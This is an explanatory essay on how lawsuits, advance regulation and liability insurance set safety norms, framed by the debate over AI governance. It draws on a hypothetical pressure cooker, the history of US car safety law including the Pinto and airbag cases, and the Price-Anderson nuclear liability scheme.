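# Litigation and Advance Regulation as Ways of Making AI Safe

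## How courts, insurers and agencies set safety norms

Litigation and advance regulation are two ways for the law to make a dangerous product safer. In litigation, an injured person sues, and the firm that caused the harm may have to pay for it. Lawyers call that duty to pay liability, and say it works *ex post*, after the fact. Advance regulation works *ex ante*, before any injury. A legislature or an agency decides what a firm must do, and the government can punish a firm that ignores the rule even if its product never injures anyone. Insurers also influence safety, because they take on a firm's liability and choose the price and the terms. Americans have tried different mixes of these on cars, nuclear plants and cigarettes, and since about 2023 lawmakers and AI companies have argued over which mix should apply to AI.

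To see how courts, insurers and agencies set safety norms, suppose a company sells 500,000 electric pressure cookers whose lids twist open even with steam still inside. A buyer named Dana opens hers too early, and the steam burns her face and arms. A $4 locking pin would have kept the lid shut.

### One burn, one lawsuit

Dana's claim is a tort, meaning a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. American tort law is mostly state law, and judges made much of it, case by case. The most common kind of tort claim is negligence. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists the four things Dana would have to prove: duty, breach, injury and causation. Duty is easy to prove here, since a company owes reasonable care to the people its product could foreseeably hurt. The main dispute will be over breach, which depends on whether a reasonable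 maker would have left out the pin. Burns clearly count as an injury, though courts are much less receptive to claims from people who have lost only money. To prove causation, Dana must show that she would not have been burned if the pin had been there. She must also show that the link between the missing pin and the burn is direct enough, which usually means that the company could have anticipated this sort of accident. That would be much harder to show if she had pried the lid off with a screwdriver.

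Dana's lawyer files the complaint, and discovery begins some months later. In discovery, each side must hand over documents and testimony. An email might turn up in which a company engineer asked for a pin two years before launch and a manager answered that there was no time. Discovery may matter more for safety than anything that happens in the courtroom, because it lets an outsider with a strong reason to look hard read what the company knew. *The American Tradition of Private Law Enforcement* (2004), by the law professor Paul Carrington, describes discovery as a power that lets private lawyers investigate business wrongdoing. Each side also hires experts. Dana's expert has to explain what a safer lid would have looked like, and in federal court the judge must first check that the expert's qualifications and methods are sound.

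By this point the company has a pretty good idea of what it should change. But no court has ordered it to change anything, and probably none will, because the two sides will most likely settle, with the company paying Dana to drop the suit. A settlement can include promises to change a product or practice, called conduct terms, but the parties are free to leave them out. If they also agree to keep the deal secret, other cooker makers learn very little from it.

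Trials have become rare. Federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, down from 4.3% in 1990, according to the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The rest include cases that settled, cases that plaintiffs dropped and cases that judges dismissed. The median case that ended at trial took 30.7 months from filing, compared with 15.6 months for all cases, according to the U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated*. State courts handle over 90% of American civil litigation by Carrington's count, and they try a somewhat larger share of their cases. *Comparative Litigation Rates* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen, 2010) cites a federal survey in which trials made up about 3% of the tort, contract and property cases that state courts finished in 2005.

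If Dana's case does get that far, the judge settles questions of law, such as what duty the company owed her, and the jury decides whether the company breached it and how much she should get. Compensatory damages are meant to cover her losses, including hospital bills, missed wages and pain. Punitive damages are added to punish and deter, and she can get them only if the company was reckless or malicious, so the engineer's email matters here too. If she wins, the verdict awards her money but doesn't specify a better lid, so the company has to work out for itself which change would keep it from losing the next case.

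The loser can appeal. An appeals court mostly looks at whether the judge got the law right, and its published opinion guides later cases in the same state, so an appeal over one woman's burn can set a standard for every cooker maker that sells there. If hundreds of buyers have sued, the trial court may also hold a few bellwether trials, in which it tries some of the suits early to show what the others are worth.

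### Three ways to judge the same cooker

Negligence depends on how the company behaved. If its engineers had tested the lid properly and nobody in the industry knew that it could open under pressure, Dana could lose, however bad her burns are.

Under strict liability, a company can be liable even if it was careful. Suppose the design did include a pin and the factory left it out of Dana's cooker. That is a manufacturing defect, a departure from the maker's own specifications, and she can recover damages without showing that anyone at the factory was careless. She still has to prove that the cooker had the defect when the company sold it and that the defect caused the burn. One reason courts give for this rule is that a business can usually bear or insure the loss better than a customer can. Courts also apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives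 in a populated area, and they are slow to add others.

A design defect is a flaw that every unit shares. All 500,000 cookers match the drawings, so comparing Dana's with the drawings won't reveal the defect, and the court needs another test. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law carry weight in court, proposed asking whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risk at reasonable cost, as described in *Reducing Risk in Product Liability*, from the trade magazine Machine Design. The $4 pin looks like such a design. This test seems a lot like negligence, even though lawyers often file product cases under "strict" liability. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes products liability as a mix of standards, some stricter and some closer to negligence, with large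 differences between states. A finding of design defect also exposes the company to more claims than a missing pin in one cooker would, because everyone else burned by the same lid could sue.

### The same pin as an advance rule

A federal agency that wanted to require the pin would need a statute giving it authority over kitchen appliances and a reason to start writing a rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lists accidents, new data, petitions from the public and lawsuits among the usual reasons, so a case like Dana's could lead to a rule.

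The agency drafts a rule, perhaps that no lid may open above a stated pressure. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft, along with an estimate of its costs and benefits. President Trump has added a "ten-for-one rule", which requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one they issue. The agency then publishes its proposal and takes comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days, and for 180 or more if the subject is complicated. Cooker makers might write that the pin really costs $9, and burn surgeons might send case histories. The agency has to reason from the evidence it has collected, answer the main criticisms and explain why it rejected the alternatives. It can't decide just by counting the letters for and against. After a second White House review, it publishes the final rule, which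 normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a major rule so that Congress has time to overturn it. In an emergency, the agency can skip the proposal.

A cooker maker that dislikes the rule can sue the agency. The court may throw the rule out if the agency acted arbitrarily, went beyond its statute or skipped a required step, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains. Courts can also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. Two Supreme Court decisions in 2024 made rules easier to challenge. One ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The other, *Corner Post*, held that the usual six-year deadline for a challenge starts when the rule injures the challenger. A company founded next year could therefore challenge a decades-old rule,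 as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) points out.

If the rule survives, inspectors check that cookers comply. A maker that ships them without the pin risks a fine, or criminal charges in an egregious case, whether or not its lids have burned anyone. The big advantage over a lawsuit is that the company can read what it must do before it sells the first cooker. The drawback is that someone at the agency has to know what makes a cooker safe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made this point about AI in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Weil argued that liability leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to work out what is safe.

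Rules and lawsuits can also conflict. Suppose the company fits the pin that the rule requires, and the pin snaps. Federal law sometimes displaces state law, including state tort claims, which is called preemption. Dana may have no case if Congress wrote the statute to preempt claims like hers, or if a court infers that it did. Congress can preserve her claim with a savings clause, which says that the statute does not displace such claims. Where nothing preempts her claim, courts usually treat obeying the rule as necessary but not sufficient for the company to escape liability, and breaking it as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

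### The same pin in an insurance policy

The company probably had liability insurance all along. To get it, the company filled in an application about what it sells, how it tests its products and who has sued it before. The insurer could refuse, ask for changes or offer a price, called the premium, which is higher for a maker with a history of burns. The policy limits what the insurer pays, say to $5 million per accident, and sets a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the company pays itself. The company must also meet conditions to keep its cover, such as reporting accidents promptly. Exclusions are losses the insurer will not pay for, commonly including deliberate injury and the cost of a recall.

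When Dana sues, the company notifies its insurer, which typically hires the defense lawyers, has a large say in whether to settle, and pays up to the policy limit. The following year, the insurer can raise the premium, require the pin, or decline to renew the policy. So the company may get its clearest instruction about the lid from an insurer, well before any jury hears the case.

Insurance can also make the company less careful. If someone else pays for burns, the company has less reason to spend $4 per cooker to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard, and it also arises when the state promises to cover a loss. Deductibles and premiums tied to a firm's safety record help, but an insurer can only reward care that it can observe.

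### Why Americans lean on lawsuits

In Europe, officials do more of this work. Carrington, writing for European lawyers, attributes the American preference for private lawsuits to an old mistrust of government. His example is the antitrust law of 1890. Congress thought the Justice Department was too weak to take on the big trusts, so it offered private plaintiffs three times their losses to sue them. Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer (2011), in *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States*, give two further reasons: a weak federal bureaucracy and a dislike of taxes, since enforcement by private lawyers costs the treasury less than enforcement by civil servants. They count ten federal statutes from the 1960s that offered private plaintiffs legal fees or extra damages, and sixty from the 1970s. Chris Hodges, who answered their questions about England, told them that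 Europeans do not regard private lawsuits as a form of public enforcement.

American procedure also encourages people to sue. Dana can hire a lawyer who takes a share of any award, and if she loses, she owes neither her lawyer's fee nor the company's legal costs. She also gets broad discovery, a jury and a chance at punitive damages. In England the loser of a civil suit usually pays the winner's costs, although people suing over an injury, as Dana is, have mostly been exempt since 2013. Kagan (2006), in *American and European Ways of Law*, adds that Americans have weaker rights to social benefits. This plausibly leads to more lawsuits too, because someone whose government pays the hospital bill has less need to sue.

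None of this requires Americans to be unusually quarrelsome. Ramseyer and Rasmusen count 5,806 civil suits per 100,000 people in the United States, 3,681 in England and 2,416 in France, and they conclude that American courts handle routine disputes much as courts in other rich democracies do. They find a small set of cases peculiar, such as class actions and suits with punitive damages, and strongly dislike them. These cases are also the most likely to frighten a large manufacturer.

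### Paying later and being careful now

According to the standard theory, which the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* lays out before testing it, a firm that must pay damages equal to the harm will treat the harm as one of its own costs, and so has a reason to be careful in advance. Suppose a company can fit 500,000 cookers with pins that prevent burns for $2 million. Without the pins, 40 people will be burned at an average loss of $150,000, or $6 million in total. A company that expects to pay all of it will fit the pins. But if only one victim in four sues and collects, the company expects to pay $1.5 million, and leaving the pins out is cheaper.

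For liability to make a firm careful, victims must notice the harm, trace it to the firm and prove it, the award must roughly match the loss, and the people who choose the design must care about a bill that may arrive years later. The firm must also be able to pay. A company worth $10 billion loses no more in a $1 trillion accident than in a $10 billion one, which is the core of what economists call the judgment-proof problem. Insurance raises the amount a firm can pay, but Weil's understanding was that policies top out at around $10 billion. Some imaginable accidents would leave no working court to make an award, or nobody alive to claim it. The harder question is what could make a firm careful about such uncompensable harm when it knows it will never pay in full.

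## Automobiles, 1916 to today: lawsuits, federal standards and compulsory insurance

Car crashes suit liability law better than most accidents do, because they happen often, the victims know at once that they are hurt, and a carmaker can usually pay what a jury awards. Cars are therefore a good test of how much lawsuits can do under fairly favorable conditions, and how much regulators and insurers still have to do.

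### Who could sue a carmaker

In the early 1900s, most Americans hurt in a badly built car could not sue the company that built it. They had bought the car from a dealer, and courts generally held that a careless manufacturer was liable only to its direct customer, a requirement called privity. Courts made exceptions for products such as poisons, which obviously endanger whoever ends up with them.

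Donald MacPherson bought his Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had not tested the wheel, which came from a reputable supplier that had sold the company 80,000 others without a known defect.

New York's highest court ruled for MacPherson anyway. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916) reasoned that a car with weak wheels is almost certain to hurt someone, and that Buick knew someone other than the dealer would ride in it. Buick therefore owed the rider reasonable care, even without a contract between them. The court also refused to let Buick blame its supplier, because a manufacturer had to put its components through "ordinary and simple tests". The rule spread slowly, even in New York. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, finds that the state's mid-level appeals courts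 hindered it about as often as they helped it.

*MacPherson* helped people whose cars broke, but most people who died on the road were in cars that had worked as designed until they crashed. For decades, carmakers and safety groups mostly blamed those crashes on drivers and focused on driver training, traffic policing and better roads. Many judges also thought manufacturers had no duty to make crashes survivable. In 1963 a federal court in Texas held that Chrysler was not liable to a child who had ridden a bicycle into the tail fins of a parked Dodge. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled in *Evans v. General Motors* that collisions are not part of a car's intended purpose, even if its maker can foresee them, and that any duty to build cars that are safer in a crash would have to come from a legislature.

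### The second collision

Traffic crashes killed about 49,000 Americans in 1965. That year the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of leaving out safer designs to save a few dollars per car. Reformers had begun to focus on what they called the second collision, when the passenger hits the inside of the car. They doubted that anyone could stop drivers from making mistakes, but engineers could reduce injuries by changes such as padding the dashboard.

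Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. The Act set up the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and gave it power to write safety standards for every new car. The standards had to be practicable, objective and aimed at a real safety need, with cost a secondary concern. Mashaw and Harfst's history of the agency, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), stresses that Congress wanted NHTSA to force carmakers to develop equipment they would not have developed on their own. Congress added a power to recall defective cars almost as an afterthought.

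The courts also expanded carmakers' duties. In 1964 Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on crash drove the steering shaft back into his head. The shaft was a solid rod that started just ahead of the front tires and ended in front of the driver. General Motors argued that it did not need to defend the design because it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer in a collision. A trial judge agreed, but the appeals court reversed the decision. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Floyd Gibson (1968) rejected the idea that collisions fall outside a car's intended use, citing an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are eventually in a crash that injures or kills someone. The court held that a company that can foresee such crashes must take reasonable care to limit the injuries.

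That duty, now called crashworthiness, covers only the harm that a bad design adds. If a driver would have broken an arm in any car, and a poorly placed steering shaft also fractured the driver's skull, the maker pays only for the skull fracture. General Motors objected that juries could not separate the added harm from the rest, and Gibson answered that juries already divided damages in other kinds of cases.

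The company also argued that Congress had now given the job of setting safety standards to a federal agency. But the 1966 act has a savings clause, so the federal standards were only a minimum, and a jury could hold a carmaker to a higher standard.

Federal standards limiting how far a steering column could move backward in a crash took effect in January 1968, shortly before the appeals court sent Larsen's case back for trial. The ruling mattered more for parts of the car that no federal standard yet covered, such as the fuel tank in a rear-end crash.

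### The Pinto

The most famous test of that duty began in May 1972, when a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at roughly 28 to 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later. Richard Grimshaw, her 13-year-old passenger, survived with severe burns over his whole body.

Judge Tamura's appeals court opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) sets out the evidence the jury heard. Ford had wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The styling left only 9 or 10 inches of crushable space behind the rear axle, where the fuel tank sat, and exposed bolts in front of the tank could puncture it. In Ford's tests, a crash at 21 miles per hour tore the tank open. A stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would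 together have cost $15.30 per car and protected the tank if a Ford Galaxie hit the car at 34 to 38 miles per hour. A former Ford executive testified that senior managers knew about the tests and went ahead with the car to save money.

The jury gave Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge made him choose between a new trial and a punitive award of $3.5 million. He took the smaller award, and the appeals court upheld it.

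In 1973, when the Pinto had been on sale for more than two years, Ford prepared a memo to argue against a proposed federal rule. The memo was about fuel leaks when cars roll over, not when they are hit from behind, and it covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers. It set the cost of an $11 improvement, $137 million, against $49.5 million in benefits, mainly from preventing 180 deaths and 180 serious burns. It used the government's figures for what a death costs society, rather than Ford's expected legal bills. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the memo notorious, and the popular account, in which Ford worked out that paying for burned customers was cheaper than fixing the car, owes a lot to that article. *Pinto Madness* put the toll at 500 burn deaths by "conservative estimates". NHTSA found 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto crashes with fire up to mid-1977, and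 did not say how many of those people would have survived without the fire. The law professor Gary Schwartz challenged the popular account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), and later scholars have added to the criticism.

The popular account is wrong about the memo and probably overstates the deaths by a wide margin, but it still seems fair to say that Ford knew about a weakness it could have fixed cheaply. The jury had other evidence, including a 1971 report to senior managers on how much Ford would save by delaying fuel-system changes. An appeals court has to read the evidence in the winner's favor, so Tamura's account presents the plaintiffs' case at its strongest.

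The lawsuit's effect is harder to determine. NHTSA had proposed a fuel-leak standard for rear-end crashes in January 1969, and carmakers opposed the stricter versions. The standard took effect with 1977 models, before the *Grimshaw* verdict, but did not cover older Pintos. NHTSA turned down a request to investigate those cars in 1974, then opened an investigation in August 1977, just after the *Mother Jones* article, which drew on documents from Grimshaw's lawyers. The verdict came in February 1978, and that June Ford recalled 1.5 million cars to fit a plastic shield and a longer filler pipe. The documents that Grimshaw's lawyers obtained and publicized may have contributed as much to the recall as the verdict did.

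Large punitive awards can also discourage companies from analyzing the risks of their designs. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi notes in *Corporate risk analysis* that the award arose partly because the company had explicitly compared the risk of fire with the cost of design changes. A cautious lawyer might conclude that engineers should stop writing such comparisons down, but a company that never makes them will probably build worse cars. The Supreme Court has since set constitutional limits on punitive damages, which led the California Court of Appeal to re-examine *Grimshaw* in *Romo v. Ford Motor*.

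### Nearly thirty years to an airbag

NHTSA's most ambitious rule was for passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part. Few Americans wore ordinary seat belts, so the potential benefit was very large. The agency first proposed passive restraints in 1969. A federal appeals court threw out most of its first rule in 1972 because it found that the crash test was not objective enough.

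The court left carmakers the alternative of fitting an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers of 1974 models hated it and complained to Congress in large numbers. Supporters estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned the agency from requiring them or any warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

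In 1977 the Carter administration issued a rule requiring carmakers to install either airbags or automatic belts in all new cars by the 1984 model year. NHTSA expected about 60% of cars to have airbags. By 1981 the companies planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, mostly a kind that owners could unhook. Under the Reagan administration, NHTSA rescinded the rule, saying it could no longer be sure of much benefit.

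State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, sued over the repeal because insurers pay for injuries that airbags would prevent. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to repeal a rule, just as it does to issue one. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags, which would have avoided any problem with automatic belts.

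The Court sent the question back to the agency instead of ordering airbags, and in 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a compromise. Carmakers would phase in passive restraints from the 1987 model year and fit them to all cars by 1990. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed mandatory seat belt laws that met federal criteria. Carmakers lobbied for belt laws, and many states passed them, but too few of the laws met the criteria, so the requirement stayed. In 1991 Congress required front airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. By then many new cars already had them.

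### From standards to recalls

The early airbag defeat was part of a pattern. Mashaw and Harfst count ten court challenges to NHTSA's rules between 1968 and 1978, and the agency lost six. Carmakers could sue before anyone had tried to comply, and judges wanted real-world evidence that a new technology would work. NHTSA had little such evidence, because it was trying to require technologies that hardly any cars had yet.

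Judges were much friendlier to recalls than to standards, so NHTSA shifted its efforts toward recalls. It won several cases that let it treat a part as defective once enough units had failed, without showing why they failed or that anyone had been hurt. Congress strengthened recalls in 1974 by requiring free repairs. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980, while no major new standard for cars took effect between 1974 and 1986.

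That was a poor trade for safety if broken parts cause few crashes. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, investigators attributed only 130, or 2.4%, to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those vehicles were old or badly maintained rather than defective. A standard can protect a driver who makes a mistake, whereas a recall only repairs a part. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that recalls have no demonstrable effect on road safety overall, though they cite a statistical model by Bae and Benitez Silva (2011) in which recalling a type of car reduces its accidents by about 10%.

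NHTSA's rulemaking picked up again around 2000, but the rules were less demanding. The agency now mostly waits for carmakers to adopt a technology and then requires the rest to do the same. One of Mashaw and Harfst's examples is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. When NHTSA required it in 2007, carmakers already planned to fit it to about 70% of their 2011 models. Companies rarely sue over rules like that. The law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the data did not support claims that rulemaking had slowed or recalls had surged. But a count of rules doesn't show whether they require anything new, and Mashaw and Harfst's case studies suggest that many did not.

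Recalls also depend on someone finding the defect, and sometimes a plaintiff's lawyer does. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power. An expert working for her parents' lawyer took apart ignition switches from several Cobalts and found that the part had changed during production without getting a new part number. NHTSA had twice considered investigating why airbags in these cars failed to go off, and twice decided against it. Some General Motors employees had known of the fault for about a decade before the company began recalling the cars in 2014. The company eventually paid compensation for 124 deaths.

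### When a federal standard blocks a lawsuit

Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was badly hurt. The car had no airbag, and the federal standard had not required one, because Dole's phase-in required passive restraints in only some 1987 models. Geier sued, claiming that leaving out the airbag was a design defect.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against her, although the savings clause had seemed to protect her claim. The majority held that the clause does not save a claim that conflicts with the purpose of a federal rule. Dole had wanted a gradual start and a mix of devices, partly so that the public would not turn against airbags as it had against interlocks. A state-law duty to put an airbag in every 1987 car would have defeated that plan.

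Carmakers then argued that whenever a federal standard gave them a choice, it blocked tort claims over the option they chose. Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan, in a rear aisle seat that had only a lap belt. The standard had allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously let her family sue. NHTSA had left the choice open mainly because it thought shoulder belts in those seats would cost too much for the benefit, and it did not particularly want a mix of belt types. So an option in a federal standard blocks a tort claim only if keeping the option open was an important aim of the rule. Congress and the states are now also fighting over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws.

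### Insured drivers and insurers' crash tests

Liability also applies to drivers, and there is better evidence on whether it changes their behavior. Massachusetts made drivers buy liability insurance in 1927. Only a few states followed before 1970, but 45 had such laws by 1997. Some states also adopted no-fault systems, in which injured drivers claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only if the injury passes a threshold. These laws guarantee victims some money, but they may also create moral hazard by giving drivers less reason to be careful.

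Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, estimated how these laws affected traffic deaths, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Dangerous roads may lead more people to buy insurance, so to isolate the effect of insurance they looked at drivers who bought it because their state began to require it. Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Each one-point fall in that share raised traffic deaths by about 2%. No-fault limits on lawsuits raised deaths by about 6%.

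The 2% figure is less certain than it sounds, because Cohen and Dehejia found no clear change when they looked directly at deaths after states made insurance compulsory. They suggest that newly insured drivers became less careful, while those who stayed uninsured, now illegally, became more careful. The no-fault estimate is also uncertain, because earlier studies disagreed. Some found more deaths, one found fewer and two found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia improved on that work by separating the effect of no-fault from that of the compulsory insurance that usually came with it. A later study, *On the road again*, is consistent with their estimates, finding higher death rates where states raised the minimum amount of cover from 1982 to 2006. If the effect is real, the threat of a lawsuit makes some difference to how carefully people drive, even though they already have a strong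 reason to avoid crashes.

Insurers have been more clearly useful as testers. Their trade associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and ten years later it hired William Haddon, the first head of the federal safety agency, as its president. In 1995 it began rating new cars in a crash test that federal standards did not require. A car going 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with 40% of its front end, as it might when clipping an oncoming car. The institute publishes the results, and carmakers advertise good ones. Many early models did badly, and carmakers redesigned them within a few years. The institute estimates that drivers of cars rated "good" are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor", though some of that difference could be because careful people buy better-rated cars.

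Carmakers also learn to design for the specific crash being tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety added a test in which only the outer quarter of the front end is hit, on the driver's side, and carmakers strengthened their cars. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. The institute began rating that side soon afterward. A federal agency would have needed a new rulemaking to add such a test, and that could have taken years.

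### Why fewer people die per mile

The US traffic death rate was about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and 1.26 in 2023. It fell by about the same proportion in the 45 years before the federal safety act as in the 57 years after it. The act may still have helped, since the rate had been rising slowly for several years before 1966. But roads, emergency medicine and attitudes to drunk driving also changed, so regulation doesn't account for the whole decline.

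NHTSA's best-known estimate of lives saved comes from *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), in which the agency's statistician Charles Kahane calculated how many more people would have died each year without equipment such as seat belts, airbags and better steering columns. The total from 1960 through 2012 was about 613,500 lives, and seat belts accounted for more than half of it. The total includes lives saved by equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily, so it overstates the effect of the standards. The benefit of seat belts also depended on people wearing them, and belt use rose from about 14% in 1983 to about 92% in 2023, largely because of the state laws that Dole's compromise had encouraged.

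Still, federal standards have the strongest claim to having saved many lives, because they put belts and safer steering columns into every new car, including the cheap ones. Nobody has a comparable figure for lawsuits against carmakers. Lawsuits paid victims and uncovered facts that regulators had missed, and fear of being sued probably led some companies to adopt new equipment before any rule required it. Insurers gave carmakers a reason to compete on safety once buyers had started to care about it.

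Lawsuits, federal standards and compulsory insurance all did much less for people outside the car. *The Automobile Manufacturer's Liability to Pedestrians for Exterior Design*, a law review note, reported that 10,600 of the 54,700 people who died in American traffic in 1971 were pedestrians. It urged courts to extend the crashworthiness doctrine to them. In 2023 traffic killed about 7,300 pedestrians, up more than 75% from 2009. Since 2005, European regulators have tested new models for the head and leg injuries their fronts would cause pedestrians. NHTSA proposed a head-impact test in 2024.

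## Nuclear power from 1957: planning for an accident no firm could pay for

Car insurers can price their policies because they see many crashes. An insurer asked to cover a nuclear plant in the 1950s had no accidents to learn from and very few plants to spread the risk over, and a single claim could have exceeded everything it owned.

### Why nobody would go first

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made private nuclear power legal by letting companies possess and use nuclear fuel. Electric utilities were interested, but one bad accident could bankrupt any of them. General Electric and other suppliers had the same worry, because people hurt by a reactor could sue the company that designed it. Suppliers and utilities told Congress that unless it limited their liability, they would probably stay out of the industry, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021),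 a report written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

In 1956 insurers formed a pool, in which many companies each take a share of the same policy, and offered $60 million of cover. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million, but $60 million was still far too little for the worst accident people could imagine.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. It was meant to guarantee victims some money and to stop the fear of ruinous claims from keeping companies out of the industry. Plant operators would buy $60 million of insurance, and the federal government promised to pay the next $500 million. Above $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars, the companies would owe nothing.

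### Who pays, and in what order

The act still provides coverage in layers, but large reactors no longer have a federal layer. Each operator must first buy the most liability insurance available on the private market, which is now $500 million per site. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family that has to abandon its house after one can't claim on its home insurance.

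Congress added a second layer of coverage in 1975. If the damage exceeds the first layer, the owners of all large reactors split the excess equally, whoever caused the accident. Their payments, called retrospective premiums, are due only after an accident. The original maximum was $5 million per reactor, so each new reactor reduced the amount the government had promised to cover by $5 million. The second layer reached $400 million in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. Together with the $160 million of private insurance then available, this came to $560 million, which left nothing for the government to cover.

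The maximum is now about $158 million per reactor, and 95 reactors are in the scheme, including a closed one in California. Together, the two layers therefore provide about $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge on the second can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). That total also caps the whole industry's liability for one accident. If damages exceed it, the act commits Congress to seek "full and prompt compensation" for the public, and the president must propose a plan. But Congress would have to vote for the money, and the act does not specify a source for it.

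The act also channels claims to the operator, whose cover extends to anyone else who might be liable, such as the reactor's designer or a company that supplied a valve. A victim can therefore claim from the operator without working out whose mistake it was. Since 1966, the operator has also had to give up most of its defenses if the NRC declares the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Victims then have to prove only their injury and loss, and that the radiation caused them. This amounts to strict liability, because they don't have to show that anyone designed or ran the reactor badly, as Richard Grimshaw had to show that Ford designed the Pinto badly. Causation could still be hard to prove, since a cancer that appears decades later may have another cause.

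Congress has renewed the act several times, most recently in 2024, and it now covers reactors licensed up to December 31, 2065. The NRC's staff had recommended extending it by only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the act as new kinds of reactor arrived (Doane, 2021, *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress*).

### A $20 billion accident

Suppose a reactor at a single-reactor site releases radiation and does $20 billion of damage to the public. The insurance pool pays the first $500 million. The remaining $19.5 billion exceeds the second layer, so the owners of all 95 reactors owe the full $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. The surcharge adds $7.9 million per reactor, or about $750 million. That leaves roughly $3.7 billion uncovered, and Congress would decide whether to pay it.

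Victims might also wait a long time. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so it would take more than six years to collect the $158 million.

The owner of the reactor that failed pays $165.9 million, the same amount that the most careful owner in the country pays for a reactor that had no part in the accident. That is less than 1% of the damage. Once the damage passes $500 million, liability gives an individual owner very little extra reason to keep the accident from getting worse, even when the damage is far below the cap. The owner does have another strong reason to be careful, because a meltdown destroys an expensive plant.

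### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, equipment failures and workers' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, and the accident had no detectable health effects. But the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, and many of them needed money for food and somewhere to stay.

The insurance pool opened a claims office within 24 hours. Its staff advanced families their living expenses and asked them to return whatever they did not spend, and people sent back several thousand dollars. The pool later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The pool paid about $71 million altogether, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. It had $140 million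 available at the time, so other reactor owners paid nothing.

No American accident has since drawn on the second layer, so collecting $15 billion from the owners of 95 reactors remains untested. Three Mile Island is good evidence that the first layer can pay claims quickly after a small accident.

Smaller claims have been expensive to handle. By the end of 2018, the pool had paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents, including about $371 million to investigate and defend claims. The pool argues that most of the class actions had no legal basis, so it considers that money well spent.

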